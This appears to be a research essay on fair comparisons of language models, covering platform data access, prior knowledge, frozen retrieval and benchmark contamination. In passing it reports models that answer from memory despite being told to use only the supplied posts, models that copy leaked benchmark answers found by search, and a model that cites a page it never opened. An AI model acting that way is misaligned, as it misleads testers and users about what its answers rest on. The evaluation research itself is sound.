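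Grok's ten runs probably drew on ten different sets of posts, so each GPT-5.5 run should use the posts from the corresponding Grok run. Otherwise, an unusually helpful set of posts could make one model look better. The study doesn't make clear whether Grok had the supplied batches as well as its own search results. If it did, GPT-5.5 should have both too.

### Fetching posts from X's archive

Researchers can also leave Grok out and search X's archive themselves. X lets enterprise customers search every post since March 2006 that is still available, with up to 500 posts per response. These customers can set the start and end times to the minute, so a tester could exclude posts made after a hurricane's landfall, whereas X Search accepts only whole days. Enterprise access requires a contract with X's sales team, but developers on the pay-per-use plan can search the full archive too.

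The difficulty is choosing which results to give the other model. At X's current price of half a cent per post, buying as many tweets as Alam and colleagues started with would cost about $17,500 for Hurricane Irma and $33,500 for Hurricane Harvey. Either purchase would also exceed the 3 million posts that X lets a pay-per-use customer read in a month. Someone therefore has to write a narrower query or draw a sample, and how well they do so influences the measured effect of data access.

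A tester can easily choose the wrong posts. The enterprise search returns the newest posts first, so a tester who asked for September 2017 and kept the first 5,000 results would get posts from the end of the month, long after Hurricane Irma had passed. GPT-5.5 might gain nothing from them, and the tester could wrongly conclude that platform data does not help the model.

### Calling X Search from another model

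A third option is to let GPT-5.5 call X Search, as Grok does. The tool does not return raw posts to an outside model, so this arrangement is less fair than it sounds.

According to the documentation for Pydantic's toolkit for building AI agents, only xAI's models can use X Search natively. An agent that runs on another company's model has to pass its search requests to an xAI model. The documentation's example is a Claude agent that delegates its searches to Grok 4.3.

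According to Nous Research's *X (Twitter) Search*, the company's agent, Hermes, sends a query to xAI, and Grok runs the search on xAI's servers. Hermes then receives an answer written by Grok, with links to posts.

GPT-5.5 would therefore work from Grok's interpretation of the posts. Suppose Grok answers that floodwater reached a hospital's generator and cut its power. Grok has already identified the cause, so GPT-5.5 only has to turn that sentence into an arrow. If GPT-5.5 then scored as well as Grok, the result would show little about how well it interprets posts. A low score might be due to causes missing from Grok's summary. This arrangement would probably make the two models look more alike than they are.

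Nous Research warns that Grok may also answer from what it learned in training when a search limited by date or account finds no posts. Hermes flags uncited answers to these limited searches, but not to searches without such limits. A test of platform access would wrongly count an answer from training as platform data. Nous Research also reports that some active accounts intermittently fail to appear in the results, so an empty search does not prove that nobody posted.

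Nous Research suggests using X Search to find candidate posts and then reading those posts through X's own interface. GPT-5.5 would then see the original text, but Grok would still have chosen the posts.

### A direct connection between GPT-5.5 and X

On June 30, 2026, about a month after the hurricane study appeared, X launched a hosted server that lets other models access its data without going through Grok. The server uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. Any compatible program can use it to search the full archive, look up users and read posts, so GPT-5.5 could write its own queries and read the results directly.

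The Next Web's *X launches hosted MCP server* (2026) points out that the service adds no new capabilities to X's API, the interface programs use to request its data. Developers could already build such a connection, but they had to host it and handle the logins themselves. So although the restriction that Jeong and colleagues describe kept them from giving GPT-5.5 the exact posts Grok had retrieved, they could still have given it access to X in another way. That would have taken more work, and the two models would have read different posts.

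### The same posts or the same search tool

These options fill the fourth cell with different things:

| Method | What GPT-5.5 reads | Who finds the posts | Does it test GPT-5.5's searching? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over Grok's posts | Original posts | Grok | No |
| Fetch posts from the archive | Original posts | The researchers | No |
| Call X Search | Grok's answer, with links | Grok | Only how it words its request |
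| Connect to X's server | Original posts | GPT-5.5 | Yes |

Whether Model B reads the posts that Model A found or searches for itself can reverse the result. In the invented storm, Model B reports 72 facts when it reads Model A's posts. Suppose it instead searches for itself, writes poor queries, and finds posts with only 50 of the facts. It reports nine tenths of them, or 45, which is fewer than the 54 it reported from the fixed file. Its access effect is +18 with Model A's posts and −9 with its own searches. The interaction changes from −3 to 24, and Model B goes from beating Model A by 12 facts to losing by 15.

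If an agency's staff collect the posts, the more relevant test is the one that gives both models the same posts. If the agency plans to let the model search unsupervised, the more relevant test is the one that gives both models the same search tool. A tester who has the resources to run both tests can also have each model read the posts that the other found, which separates skill at finding posts from skill at reading them.

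Giving both models the same tool means moving Grok to X's server as well and switching off X Search. X Search can look for posts by meaning, while X lists full-archive, user and news searches for its server but no search by meaning. If Grok kept X Search and GPT-5.5 used the server, part of any gap could come from the tools. However, the common tool might put Grok at a disadvantage if xAI trained it to use X Search. Running Grok once with each tool would show how much X Search affects its results.

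### What the posts cost

X charges $0.005 to read a post, so buying as many posts as the study supplied would cost only about $49 for Irma and $53 for Harvey. X normally charges once for a post that a developer requests several times on the same UTC day, so repeating runs that day need not raise the cost as it would with X Search.

Reading a post with a model costs much less than fetching it. xAI's *Pricing* lists Grok 4.3's input at $1.25 per million tokens, so reading a 50-token post once costs about 1/80 as much as fetching it.

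Running a new search for every batch would cost more. Ten runs over the study's 1,026 batches make 10,260 requests. If each request fetched as much as the one in xAI's sample record, which cost 25 cents, the total would be about $2,565 before token costs. A university team could probably pay that for one comparison, but perhaps not for 20 storms and several models.

### Who may use the posts, and for what

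X's terms may be a bigger obstacle than its prices. *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model* (Duong, 2026) reports that the pay-per-use plan replaced flat-rate plans at $200 and $5,000 in April 2026. X intends the plan for hobbyists, prototypes and applications with few users, and larger commercial uses still need an enterprise contract. According to X's summary of its developer rules, government use also requires an enterprise contract. So a public emergency agency could not use the pay-per-use plan to connect GPT-5.5 to X's data.

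Enterprise customers can negotiate discounts and higher limits, but they remain subject to X's ban on training models with its content. Grok is exempt, according to X's *Restricted Use Cases*. A tester can give GPT-5.5 the same posts as Grok, but Grok may also have been trained on X posts. If Grok still did better, that training might be part of the reason.

Because of the training ban, a tester who sends posts to GPT-5.5, and therefore to OpenAI, would need to make sure that OpenAI does not train on them. X's pay-per-use agreement also forbids passing X's content to third parties except where the agreement allows it. X publishes instructions for connecting Claude and other outside tools to its server, which suggests that it accepts other companies' models reading posts. It is less clear whether X also accepts a tester separately uploading a large file of posts.

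X makes some concessions to researchers, but these help more with sharing data than with getting it. X prefers that people share post IDs, which the recipient uses to fetch the text. Academics doing non-commercial research may share any number of IDs. People may also send each recipient up to 50,000 full posts per day, but may not publish them openly. The study's 20,486 supplied posts are under the daily limit, so one team could send another a file of that size but could not attach it to a paper.

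The European Union's Digital Services Act gives some researchers a legal route to platform data. X's agreement limits these researchers to studying systemic risks in the EU, so a comparison of two models on a Texas hurricane would be unlikely to qualify. *X/Twitter*, an assessment by the Rio de Janeiro research laboratory NetLab UFRJ, rates access to users' posts on X as "Limited" in Brazil, the EU and the UK, and identifies cost as a barrier.

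X also forbids using its API to measure X's performance or functionality for benchmarking or competitive purposes. A study of how well two models read posts does not obviously break this rule, but it might if it also reported how often X's search missed relevant posts. A team that plans to publish search results in detail should ask X first.

### Posts that no longer exist

A tester can't buy a post that its author has deleted, even with permission and money. X's archive search leaves out deleted posts, and Grok can't fetch them. The study's supplied tweets date from 2017, and some have probably disappeared from X since then. The supplied file and X in 2026 may therefore each contain posts that the other lacks.

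Deletion also makes it harder to repeat the fourth cell, in which GPT-5.5 reads the posts Grok read. X requires developers to make reasonable efforts to remove deleted posts from their own copies, and to remove them within 24 hours if X or the author asks in writing. If one team shares the post IDs and another fetches the posts a year later, some will be missing, and GPT-5.5 will read less than Grok did. Fetching the posts on the day of Grok's run and testing GPT-5.5 immediately would keep the loss small. A team that starts later can count the IDs that return nothing, then rerun Grok on the surviving posts so both models have the same evidence.

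## What models can answer without the evidence

Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 have different information even when they read the same posts, because each has its own prior knowledge. Both finished training long after the hurricanes of 2017. Oracle's *xAI Grok 4.3* lists the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends, as December 2025. The official report on Harvey had been public for almost eight years by then. When a model draws a correct arrow from heavy rain to flooding, it may have read about the link in a post, learned it from the report, or inferred it from what heavy rain usually does.

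Prior knowledge alone can put one model ahead of another. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. On questions resolved in the last three months of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2 had a Brier score of 0.136 and GPT-5.1 had 0.204 (lower is better). DeepSeek's training data ran to about the end of that year, while GPT-5.1's stopped in September. DeepSeek lost its lead on questions resolved too late for either model to know the answer, scoring 0.23 to GPT-5.1's 0.21.

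A company that owns a platform can also train its model on the platform's old posts, which X forbids other developers to do. SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), published under xAI's new name, lists posts, images, audio and video from X among that model's pre-training data. The company says it leaves out users who have opted out. The summary covers Grok 4.5 and 4.6 but not Grok 4.3, which the hurricane study used, and training practice has changed between versions. In 2024 the technology news site Thurrott quoted an X support page stating that Grok "has not been pre-trained on X data", although X was by then using public posts for training and fine-tuning.

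### The hurricane test with uninformative posts

Jeong and colleagues checked for prior knowledge by replacing the posts with CrisisMMD posts that carried no useful information about the disasters, 677 for Irma and 799 for Harvey. They switched off search and asked for causal graphs again, with ten runs per storm. A model that relied only on the posts should have drawn no arrows.

| | F1 | Edge precision | Edge recall |
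|---|---|---|---|
| Irma, GPT-5.5 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| Irma, Grok 4.3 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Irma, Mistral-7B (a small open model) | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Harvey, GPT-5.5 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Harvey, Grok 4.3 | declined | declined | declined |
| Harvey, Mistral-7B | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.11 |

On Irma, every arrow that GPT-5.5 drew in its ten runs was correct, but it missed an average of 8.6 arrows per run. These were 72 per cent of the arrows in the reference graph, which implies that the reference has 12 arrows and GPT-5.5 found an average of 3.4. An arrow drawn at random between two of the eight factors would be correct about 21 per cent of the time (12 out of 56).

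GPT-5.5's answers clearly drew on some prior knowledge, but it may have been about hurricanes in general rather than Irma. The prompt named the storm and listed the factors to choose from, and connecting a storm with flooding takes no special knowledge. Repeating the test with an invented storm name would help to separate general knowledge of hurricanes from knowledge of Irma. On Harvey, GPT-5.5 drew about three arrows per run and got roughly half of them right.

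GPT-5.5 led Grok on Irma by about 1.6 standard errors, so the control does not clearly show that either model knew more about that storm.

The score from pure guessing is harder to determine. Jeong and colleagues report an F1 of 0.12 for random graphs, which they describe as joining each pair of listed factors with a probability of 0.5. Such graphs would leave almost no factor unconnected, so their node recall should be close to 1, but the paper reports 0.30. With a list of ten factors, for example, they would have an F1 of roughly 0.4. GPT-5.5's F1 of 0.41 on Harvey may therefore come more from the supplied list than from anything the model learned in training.

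### What Grok's refusal shows

Jeong and colleagues read Grok's refusal on Harvey as a sign of a stricter standard of evidence. The prompt told models without search to rely solely on the posts, so declining was the right response, and an emergency agency should prefer it to a plausible but unsupported graph. But Grok did not apply that standard to Irma, where the posts were just as empty and it drew nearly four arrows per run. Refusing on one of two storms is weak evidence that Grok generally applies a stricter standard.

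Grok's refusal is no evidence of how much it can answer from memory. A model that had memorized nothing about Harvey would leave the page blank, and so would one that had memorized the whole report but followed the instruction not to answer from memory. Scoring the refusal as zero would suggest that Grok had memorized nothing, and leaving it out would remove half the comparison. GPT-5.5's scores have a milder form of the same problem, because they show only what it supplied from memory despite the instruction not to, and it may be able to supply more.

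Stronger instructions are unlikely to solve this. Li and colleagues told their models to use only knowledge from before January 2023, then compared questions whose outcomes the models could have learned in training with questions whose outcomes they could not. The instruction left 52 per cent of the gap. Reading the models' explanations didn't help much either. When asked to reason step by step, the models trained for reasoning kept 98.8 per cent of their explanations free of later facts, yet their forecasts showed a larger gap than those of the other models. A tester who adds "use only these posts" to a prompt can't assume the model has done so, even if its explanation cites only posts.

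### Why the control scores can't be subtracted

GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 on the informative Irma posts and 0.58 on the uninformative ones, but the difference of 0.13 is not necessarily how much the posts helped. The equivalent calculation for Grok would use its score without search, 0.72, and give a difference of 0.18. Grok has no control score on Harvey, so the difference can't be calculated there.

The two tests also differ in size. The main Irma test had 492 batches of 20 posts, whereas the 677 uninformative posts made only 34 batches. The study merges the arrows from every batch into one graph, so more batches give a model more chances to add an arrow from memory. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of drawing a particular arrow from memory in each batch, that arrow has a 29 per cent chance of being in the final graph after 34 batches and a 99 per cent chance after 492. With a full-sized set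 of uninformative posts, GPT-5.5 might have scored well above 0.58, or below it if it also remembered arrows that are not in the reference. Running the models on 677 informative posts would remove this difference in size.

Posts also overlap with prior knowledge. If a model already knows that rain caused the flooding, a post saying so won't measurably improve its score, even though the post alone would have been enough to answer the question. Subtracting the model's score without posts from its score with them therefore attributes the whole overlap to prior knowledge.

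Whether the informative posts helped depends on the measure. GPT-5.5's Irma graphs needed fewer changes to match the reference with the uninformative posts (8.6) than with the informative ones (9.6). The informative posts added two correct arrows per run, but also three that the reference lacks. Like Grok's extra arrows on Harvey, some of those three may describe real events that the official report left out.

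### Closed-book scores on a test of searching

A *closed-book run*, with no search and no supplied documents, measures prior knowledge more directly. *LiveBrowseComp* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models this way on BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions designed to require long web searches. Each model answered between 20.4 and 44.5 per cent of the questions correctly at least once in four attempts. *Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.5 could answer up to 28 per cent of BrowseComp without searching, while open models built on a smaller Qwen model averaged 1.5 per cent. Even if all these models received the same search results, they would not have the same information to answer from.

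Models with similar scores when using search can differ widely in how much they answer without it. With search, MiniMax M2.5 answered 73.0 per cent of BrowseComp at least once in four attempts, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 69.8 per cent. Without search, MiniMax answered 44.5 per cent and DeepSeek 20.4, so search added 28.5 points for MiniMax and 49.4 for DeepSeek. MiniMax also had less room to improve. Assuming each model could still answer everything it had answered without search, MiniMax used search to solve 51 per cent of its remaining questions, and DeepSeek solved 62 per cent.

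These closed-book scores don't measure knowledge alone. Fan and colleagues prompted models to make their best guess when uncertain, and allowing four attempts rewards guessing. A model with a one-in-ten chance on each attempt will be right at least once 34 per cent of the time. They also turned off DeepSeek-V4-Pro's extended reasoning in the closed-book runs but left it on for the GLM and Kimi models, which may be part of why DeepSeek seemed to know the least.

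### Search without the supporting documents

Fan and colleagues next gave the models a search tool that could not find the answers. They used BrowseComp-Plus, a subset of BrowseComp with its own library of labelled documents, and removed every document that supported a correct answer. The remaining documents were irrelevant, though some looked relevant.

The average score for six models fell from 26.1 per cent in the closed-book runs to 6.2 per cent, so the models apparently did not fall back on what they knew. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5 to 8.0 per cent and Kimi K2.6 from 25.5 to 2.3.

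Fan and colleagues argue that the models mostly use search to confirm their own guesses and go wrong when they find no confirmation. This fits their search records, in which the key information in more than half of the queries had first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a search result. When a search returned supporting evidence, the four models they examined used it less than a third of the time.

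But the prompts may explain part of the fall. The closed-book prompt called for an educated guess, whereas the default prompt for search runs called for cross-checked evidence and included a warning against unsupported speculation. A model that could guess the right answer might have withheld it in a search run because it found no support. Running both conditions with the same instruction to guess would show how much of the fall came from the useless searches themselves.

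Adding a data source can lower a model's score. For example, GPT-5.5 might do worse with a file of misleading posts than with no posts.

### Questions about the previous 90 days

To keep models from answering from prior knowledge, Fan and colleagues wrote 335 questions that each depend on at least one fact published in the 90 days before they built the set. They drew on records of news events, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports matches and earthquakes, and left out famous events, which models might pick up quickly through later training. Checkers discarded a question if they could replace all its recent sources with older ones, or if any of three people solved it within 30 minutes.

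Every model's closed-book accuracy was below 2 per cent. With search, the 11 models averaged between 28.0 and 43.2 per cent over four attempts, compared with 51.4 to 77.3 per cent on BrowseComp. People who tried both sets solved 31 per cent of the new questions and 30 per cent of the BrowseComp ones, so the new questions do not seem harder to research.

The order of the models changed, but less than the most prominent examples suggest. GLM 5.1 led the open models on BrowseComp with 68.0 but scored 33.9 on the new questions, while DeepSeek v3.2 rose from last place overall (51.4) to sixth (37.6). Fan and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.74 between the two tests, where 1 would mean the same order. Their published scores give a correlation of 0.77, or 0.92 if DeepSeek v3.2 is excluded. Four closed models, from ByteDance, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, took the top four places on the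 new questions and four of the top five on BrowseComp. With 335 questions, each score has a standard error of up to about 2.7 points, so the order among those four is uncertain.

Fan and colleagues attribute the changes to some models relying more on prior knowledge than others. If so, the models with the highest closed-book scores should have fallen the most.

| | Closed-book score | Fall from BrowseComp to LiveBrowseComp |
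|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 32.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5 | 30.7 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3 | 34.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5 | 23.1 |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3 | 30.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7 | 30.1 |

The link between how many questions a model could answer from memory and how far its score fell is weak. MiniMax could answer about twice as many from memory as most of the other models, but its score fell by a typical amount. Prior knowledge probably explains much of the general drop, but the new questions also cover different subjects, and a model may have trained on tasks that resemble BrowseComp.

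Scores on recent questions also depend on the *harness*, the program that gives a model its prompts and tools and sets its limits. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 38.3 in Fan and colleagues' harness and 48.1 several months later in the one Pang and colleagues used. That difference is nearly as large as the spread among the open models in the original test.

### When search finds the test's answers

Recent questions keep a model from remembering the answers, but it may still find them online once someone has published the test. LiveBrowseComp itself is on Hugging Face, where researchers share datasets. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) named this problem. A search returns material derived from the test, often the question with its answer, and the model can copy the answer instead of working it out.

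In one study, researchers ran three of Perplexity's search models on three benchmarks of difficult or factual questions and flagged every case in which a model retrieved a copy of the benchmark from Hugging Face. This happened on about 3.4 per cent of questions from Humanity's Last Exam, about 1 per cent from SimpleQA, and 1.9 to 4.2 per cent from GPQA. In one case, a model discarded its own calculation and used the published answer.

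The flagged questions might simply have been easier, so Han and colleagues ran them again with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on them dropped by about 15 percentage points. The effect on a whole benchmark is

inflation = share of questions with a leak × fall in accuracy on those questions when the leak is blocked

For Humanity's Last Exam, that is about 3.4 per cent of 15 points, or half a point. This estimate is low because the detector recognised only Hugging Face addresses that contained the benchmark's name, so it would have missed the same questions on a blog.

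Leaked answers can raise a model's score enough to change its ranking. Pang and colleagues blocked known sources of BrowseComp answers for five models, and the models' scores fell by between 0.1 and 5.1 points. Agents-A1 fell the most, from 63.4 to 58.3, which put it behind Pang and colleagues' own model at 61.6. Agents-A1 had reached leaked material on 11.2 per cent of questions, and its accuracy on those questions fell from 91.6 to 46.5 per cent.

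However, a high leak rate does not always inflate scores much. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines medical benchmarks, whose questions circulate widely on exam-preparation sites. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both question and answer for 60 of 100 questions, but it scored 99 per cent with search and 97 per cent without, so the leaks are unlikely to have added more than two points. On another benchmark, MedMCQA, Tongyi DeepResearch found the published answer to about a quarter of the questions, and search raised its score from 72.5 to 87.3 per cent. If the leaked questions were otherwise as hard as the rest, the leaks account for only about 2.4 points of that 14.8-point gain.

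The risk of leaks also differs between search tools, which matters when the models being compared use different ones. Han and colleagues found that Claude, Gemini and OpenAI models almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link. Valyu, a research agent that seems to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, had no leaks on the 100 questions that exposed leaks in Gemini, but its leak rate was 78 per cent on a benchmark made from PubMed articles. A model with native access to X could have a similar problem if someone has posted a test's answers there. The Harvey report's lead author, for example, posted its main findings on X.

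### What each control leaves open

The simplest control is a closed-book run. For the hurricane task, a tester would give the model the storm's name and the list of factors, but no posts, and ask for the graph. The result shows roughly how well the model can score from what it already knows, but not how much of that knowledge it uses once it has posts. It also helps show whether the evidence adds anything. In the forecasting test by El Lahib and colleagues, the model did about as well with no documents as with pages free of later information, so those pages had added almost nothing. Memorised test answers need a separate check, because a closed-book score doesn't distinguish them from general knowledge. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that test items now turn up even in models that have had only their initial training. It looks for leaked questions by having the model continue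 their text, and gives no credit for the ones it detects.

Irrelevant inputs keep the format of the real test, so they show what a model adds from memory when it is given material to read. They can't show whether a model that doesn't answer lacks the knowledge or is being cautious, and they may distract a model from something it knows. They may also contain clues. Alam and colleagues collected their tweets by keyword, so a post with no useful information for relief workers could still mention wind or flooding.

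Testing models on events after their training cutoff prevents them from recalling the outcome, but they can still use general knowledge. A model with no training data about a storm can still guess that rain caused the floods. Testers should also leave a margin after the stated cutoff, because the training data may extend past it. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* gives a pretraining cutoff of January 2026, while the company's training summary, which also covers the later Grok 4.6, lists data up to June 2026 and mentions continuous refinement after that. For hurricanes, the official report that serves as the answer key takes months to appear, and by then newer models may have trained on news about the storm. Testers can avoid this problem by running the models during the storm and grading the saved answers later.

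Date limits on search restrict only the evidence a model can retrieve. A perfect limit on Grok's searches would have kept out the 2018 posts about the Harvey report, but not whatever Grok had learned about the report in training. Date limits are also far from perfect on the open web. El Lahib and colleagues found at least one page that revealed the answer for 41 per cent of questions on Google and 55 per cent on DuckDuckGo. Leaks were less common for more recent questions. About 46 per cent of the pages Google returned for questions from 2021 contained later information, compared with 27 per cent for questions from 2025. A page can also reveal an answer by what it omits. One search returned a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran that ran to 2025 and listed no war, so a model could infer the answer to a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

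To keep out an event's outcome, the date limit on search results has to fall before the outcome was known, but to keep out a test's published answers, it only has to fall before the test's release. Han and colleagues set the limit one day before release, and scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA dropped but stayed well above those without search. Some of that drop may come from losing legitimate pages published later. Some leaks may also have survived, because Perplexity's filter can miss pages that lack a recorded date.

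## Giving every model the same stored evidence

Date limits and website blocks keep out some unwanted pages, but two models that search the live web will still read different pages. A tester can prevent this by saving the evidence in advance and giving every model the same copy. The copy can be a text in the prompt, a list of search results, or a whole collection that the models search themselves, and each form tests different skills.

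| What every model receives | What the model still has to do | Example with hurricane posts |
|---|---|---|
| The same text in the prompt | Read and interpret it | Every model reads the same 20 posts |
| The same stored search results | Choose which results to open, then read them | Every model sees the same ten previews and can open the full threads |
| The same searchable collection | Write queries, choose results, read them, and decide when to stop | Every model searches the same 20,486 posts with the same tool |

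The rerun of Grok 4.3 on GPT-5.5's posts gave both models the same text, so its scores don't measure how well they search. Having both models search a shared collection does measure this, while still giving them access to the same material. Prior knowledge affects scores in all three designs, so the studies below also test models without the evidence.

Running one model on the same questions in two of these designs can show which weak skill lowers its score. If it answers correctly when the right page is in its prompt, but not when it has to pick that page from a list, its problem is choosing pages.

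### One set of news summaries for every forecaster

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes Prophet Arena, a forecasting test that puts the same text about an event in every model's prompt. The questions come from Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on events such as football matches and political decisions. For each event, GPT-4o searches the web and writes short summaries of the pages it finds. Every model receives those summaries and the current market prices, then gives a probability for each outcome. The study covers 1,367 events that resolved before October 11, 2025, about three quarters of them in sport.

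GPT-5 had the best Brier score at 0.184, and Grok 4 scored 0.189. Each score has a margin of error of about 0.006, so neither model has a clear lead.

A program that ignored the news and copied the market prices would have scored 0.187 and come third, behind two versions of GPT-5. The shared text therefore already contained a forecast about as good as the best model's, and a model could do well by copying it. But DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.303, worse than answering 50 per cent every time.

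Yang and colleagues used a random sample of 100 events to test how much each part of the text helped. The models did best on average with both summaries and prices, and worst with neither. They did nearly as well with prices alone as with both, although the scores varied more. The summaries seemed to help more with politics than with sport or entertainment.

Sources can also make forecasts worse. The study compares two almost identical questions about the price of Bitcoin, one for July 4, 2025 and one for July 9. Adding the summaries improved the forecasts for one date and worsened them for the other, but the paper contradicts itself about which. In its fuller account, the July 4 summaries made the forecasts worse, and they do look poor. One described Bitcoin as testing $70,000, while another had it trading at $107,024. If a tester gives every model the same saved sources, every model also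 receives the errors in them, and the scores depend partly on how well each model ignores those errors.

Models often gave different predictions even with the same text. Before a match between Real Madrid and Al Hilal in June 2025, GPT-4o gave Real Madrid a 70 per cent chance of winning, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave it 79 per cent. Both had the same ten summaries and the same prices, so data access can't explain the difference. GPT-4o gave more weight to Real Madrid's line-up problems and new coach, while Gemini gave more weight to the injury of Al Hilal's top scorer.

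The models read GPT-4o's notes on the articles rather than the articles themselves, so GPT-4o had already selected the information they would see. Grok would similarly filter posts if GPT-5.5 received them through X Search. The test measures how well models weigh another model's notes, and is weaker evidence of how well they would read the originals.

### Adding documents can widen the gap

In *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox*, Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how scores change with the documents in the prompt. Doctoral students wrote questions based on theoretical papers from 2023 to 2025 and saved a small set of documents for each question, 6.5 on average. Some of the documents contain the concepts (such as theorems and formulas) that the answer requires. Others are on the same subject but don't help. Fourteen models answered the questions under four conditions, with these percentages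 correct:

| | Question only | Relevant documents | Relevant and distracting documents | List of the concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 14 models | 55.9 | 62.9 | 51.2 | 75.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.8 | 71.4 | 71.1 | 83.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64.2 | 68.3 | 53.7 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 49.3 | 52.0 | 40.0 | 72.4 |

The relevant documents raised the average by 7 points, and adding the distracting ones lowered it by almost 12. Twelve of the 14 models did worse with the full set than with no documents. Even with only relevant documents, the average was 12.5 points lower than with a list of the concepts, so picking out the right ideas from a text is a large part of the difficulty.

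GPT-5.2's lead over Gemini 3 Pro depends heavily on which documents both models receive. It is 1.6 points with no documents, 3.1 with the relevant ones, and 17.4 with the full set. Compared with no documents, the full set raises GPT-5.2's score by 5.3 points and lowers Gemini 3 Pro's by 10.5, so the interaction (the difference between the two access effects) is 15.8 points. Giving two models the same inputs therefore does not produce a single measure of the gap between them.

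In the hurricane study, human annotators had already labelled the supplied posts for relevance. Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 scored about the same on that file, but they might not on a raw file full of jokes, adverts and old photographs. Jeong and colleagues could test this by mixing their uninformative posts into the informative batches.

Ying and colleagues think that documents make models abandon a workable approach from memory without building a new one from the text. Truncation may also have contributed to the 12-point drop. The team removed the middle of texts longer than 30,000 characters so that inputs would fit every model, but the paper doesn't make clear whether this limit applied to each document or to the whole set. If it applied to the whole set, adding distracting documents could have pushed relevant passages out of the prompt.

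The question-only scores are also surprisingly high. The students kept a question only if a model such as DeepSeek-R1 failed it three times without the concepts, yet the 14 models averaged 55.9 per cent when given only the question. The models must have learned the concepts in training or worked them out. A question that one model can't answer from prior knowledge may still be answerable by another.

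### Ten stored results for each question

*Frozen retrieval* is search that returns the same stored results to every model. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) used it in *Retrieved but Not Read* to find out why models with search still give outdated answers. They collected 225 facts that changed after February 16, 2026, the latest training cutoff reported for any of their models. The facts include footballers' clubs, companies' revenues and clauses in drug labels.

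For 223 of the facts, the team ran a search on Brave, a commercial search engine, and saved ten results, each with a title, an address and a snippet of text. Models could search, open pages, and look for words within a page. Every search for a given fact returned the same ten results, however the model worded its query. In 62 cases the page with the correct answer was not among the top ten, so the team inserted it, which made the stored results better than those from the real search.

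Seven model configurations used the stored results. One of them, GPT-5.6 Luna (the lightest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models), also answered the questions with OpenAI's live web search. The table shows percentages for Luna and two open models.

| | Correct on plain questions | Correct on claim checks | Answered without opening a page |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, live search | 93.5 | 97.5 | 53.6 |
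| GPT-5.6 Luna, stored results | 91.8 | 89.6 | 9.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b, stored results | 92.4 | 93.1 | 2.6 |
| gemma-4-31b, stored results | 92.0 | 77.2 | 64.6 |

A plain question might ask which club a footballer plays for. A claim check asks whether a statement is accurate, and the statement may contain the outdated fact. The accuracy figures exclude replies in which the model declined to answer. The last column pools all the prompt types in the study, so it does not cover exactly the same replies as the other two columns.

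### Similar accuracy from different behaviour

On plain questions, Luna's scores with live and stored results differ by 1.7 points, which is less than one standard error, but it reached its answers differently. With live search it answered more than half the time from snippets alone, whereas with stored results it nearly always opened a page. The similar scores therefore don't show that the stored test reproduces what Luna does in everyday use.

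A model that reads pages and one that relies on snippets can reach the same answer, because a snippet often contains it. At least one stored snippet had the current figure for 90 per cent of the financial facts, compared with 8 per cent for drug labels. A question set will hide the difference between the two models if snippets contain many of the answers.

That difference matters when the snippet is out of date. In August 2026, the team asked Luna whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal, although Enrique Lores had taken over on March 1. Luna searched once, got 18 results, opened none of them, and wrongly confirmed the claim, citing PayPal's website.

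The same problem is clearer with the two open models, since both used the stored results. On plain questions, gpt-oss-120b and gemma-4-31b scored within half a point of each other, although gpt-oss-120b almost always opened a page and gemma-4-31b usually didn't. On claim checks they were 16 points apart, a gap that a test with only plain questions would have missed.

Across all seven configurations, 6.4 per cent of replies based only on snippets were outdated, compared with 1.3 per cent of replies that cited a page the model had opened. Opening pages may not explain the whole difference, because the smallest model, qwen3-8b, answered from snippets most often and was also the least accurate on plain questions.

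The difference between live and stored search also cannot be attributed to access alone. OpenAI's tool returned about 23 results per search instead of ten, which may have given Luna less reason to open pages. The stored version ran in a different harness and had the text of only about four of the ten listed pages, though always the one with the correct answer. Some of its claim checks also reused pages that the model had opened for a paired question. Any of these differences could have contributed to the eight-point drop on claim checks, which is nearly five standard errors and too large to explain by chance.

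The stored test picks up some of the same weaknesses as live use. On prompts where Luna's live answer had cited a page that contradicted the answer, 20 per cent of the replies with stored results had the same fault, compared with under 5 per cent on other prompts.

### Moving the page from the list to the prompt

Walters and colleagues also ran three models in two of the designs, using 50 outdated claims about athletes who had changed clubs. In one design, the model had to find the athlete's Wikipedia page among the ten stored results, while in the other, the prompt already contained the page.

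With the list, gemma-4-31b endorsed 14 of 50 outdated claims, all without opening a page. With the page in its prompt, it endorsed none. The model could evidently use the page, so its failures came from not opening it. For gpt-oss-20b, the number fell from 11 of 47 to 1 of 50. For qwen3-8b, it only halved, from 16 of 49 to 8 of 49, so that model also has trouble using a page even when it is in the prompt.

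How well a model uses a page depends partly on the harness. When a model searches, each page it opens is added after the question. In another task, models had to find the outdated line in a list of facts. Rerunning 157 failed replies with the full prompt repeated after each opened page produced 41 correct answers, about a quarter.

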